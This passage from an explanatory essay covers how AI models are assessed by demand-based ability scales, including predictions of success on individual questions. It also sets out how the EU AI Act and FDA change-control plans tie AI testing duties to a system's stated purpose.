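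A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, much like METR's 50% time horizon. The estimate uses only questions where no other demand exceeds the one being measured, since otherwise a model could fail for another reason. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Adding many copies of the hardest questions to the test would push that percentage below 40%, but the ability would remain 4.3.

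To see what 4.3 means in practice, suppose that success follows the curve

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(d − 4.3))

where d is the demand of the question. The steepness of this curve is invented. The model would then succeed on 57% of questions at level 4, 79% at level 3 and 91% at level 2, so a hospital that needs dependable answers has to stay well below the headline figure.

A buyer who has both profiles can often see why a model will fail. Suppose its abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model has more than enough ability on three scales, but it will probably fail because the task demands 4 on the second scale and the model has only 2. Improving its ability on the other three scales would raise its overall average but wouldn't help with this task.

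To make more exact predictions, Zhou and colleagues train a separate program for each model. The program estimates the model's probability of success from the question's 18 demands and a rating of how hard the answer is to guess. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary by one of the institutions behind the work, reports that these predictions are about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. On familiar kinds of question, the method separated successes from failures about as well as the best alternatives, and its probabilities were more reliable. Its advantage was greatest on tasks and benchmarks that were not in the program's training data.

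The program's 88% accuracy is less impressive for a very good model than for a mediocre one. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly, someone who always predicts success will be right 80% of the time. Predictions are most useful when they identify failures, so a buyer should also ask how many of the model's failures the program correctly predicts.

The "unseen" tasks are also benchmark questions in text form. Few questions in the collection demand much social understanding or spatial reasoning, so it provides little evidence of a model's ability in those areas. A rating of a medical question can include the knowledge needed to answer it, but it leaves out the effect of a person forgetting to mention a symptom, which also influenced the result in the Oxford trial. Somebody also has to see a task before rating its demands, so the method doesn't help with the implant manufacturer's warning.

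### Evidence for a stated purpose in European law

Regulators deal with the problem of reuse by making companies declare what a system is for. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions, as set out in the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. This declaration works much like the stated driving conditions of an automated car.

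The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Providers must test these systems against measures and thresholds that they set in advance to suit the intended purpose. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, and providers must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and by what measure. The Act sets no pass mark and leaves much of the detail to technical standards and to benchmarks, whose development the European Commission is to encourage.

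In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) at the Commission's own research centre reviewed about 110 studies. Their findings mostly concern weaknesses in AI benchmarks, and they warn against relying on benchmarks too heavily. A provider that uses a benchmark to demonstrate accuracy may meet the documentation requirements without protecting anyone if the benchmark measures something else.

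The Act also covers changes of purpose. Suppose the hospital takes its letter-routing model, which is probably not a high-risk system, and uses it to decide which emergency patients doctors see first. Because the Act lists emergency triage as high-risk, this change makes the hospital the provider in law, with the provider's duties. Those duties include testing the model, and its 98.9% score on letters does not meet that requirement.

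These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment has postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other European safety laws cover. Until then, a hospital that repurposes its model may have to follow other laws, such as those on medical devices, but not these parts of the AI Act.

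A general-purpose model has no single purpose to test against, so the EU AI Act treats it separately. Since 2 August 2025, makers of new general-purpose models have had to document them and give information to companies that build on them. Makers of models already on sale by then have until August 2027 to comply. Makers of models with "high-impact capabilities" have further duties, including evaluations and adversarial tests.

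Benchmarks can help decide which models belong in that group, but the Act also presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations belongs there. The amount of computing is a crude guide to what a model can do, but it is much easier to check than a claim about reasoning, and nobody has to agree on a definition first.

### Planned changes under American rules

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its intended use is medical. The FDA judges the intended use from evidence such as labels, advertisements and company statements. It reviews the device for that use, and the company generally needs a new review before making a major change to the use or a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

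This fits poorly with software that engineers retrain every few months. In December 2022 Congress therefore allowed companies to submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. The FDA published its final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A plan describes the intended changes, explains how the company will make and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make those changes without another review, as long as it follows the plan.

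A plan for a sepsis model might allow the company to retrain it for each new hospital. To use invented figures, the plan could require tests on at least 500 local sepsis cases and a minimum AUC of 0.80. If the model fell short, the company couldn't switch on the alerts. Each hospital would get a locally tested model, and the company wouldn't have to apply again for every site. The European Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn in use. Changes don't require a new assessment if the provider planned them and the original assessment covered them.

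Such plans work for changes a company anticipates, because the company has to describe a change before it can say how it will test it. The FDA expects the changes to stay within the device's intended use, so a company can't use a plan to turn a sepsis model into a stroke model.

Rules based on a system's stated purpose are weakest when users decide what to use it for. The people in the Oxford trial consulted ordinary language models about medical problems, as many people do at home. If a company never presents its chatbot as a medical product, it may not have to show regulators that the chatbot gives good medical advice, however many people ask for it. Only a trial with real users, such as the Oxford one, would show whether they get good advice.
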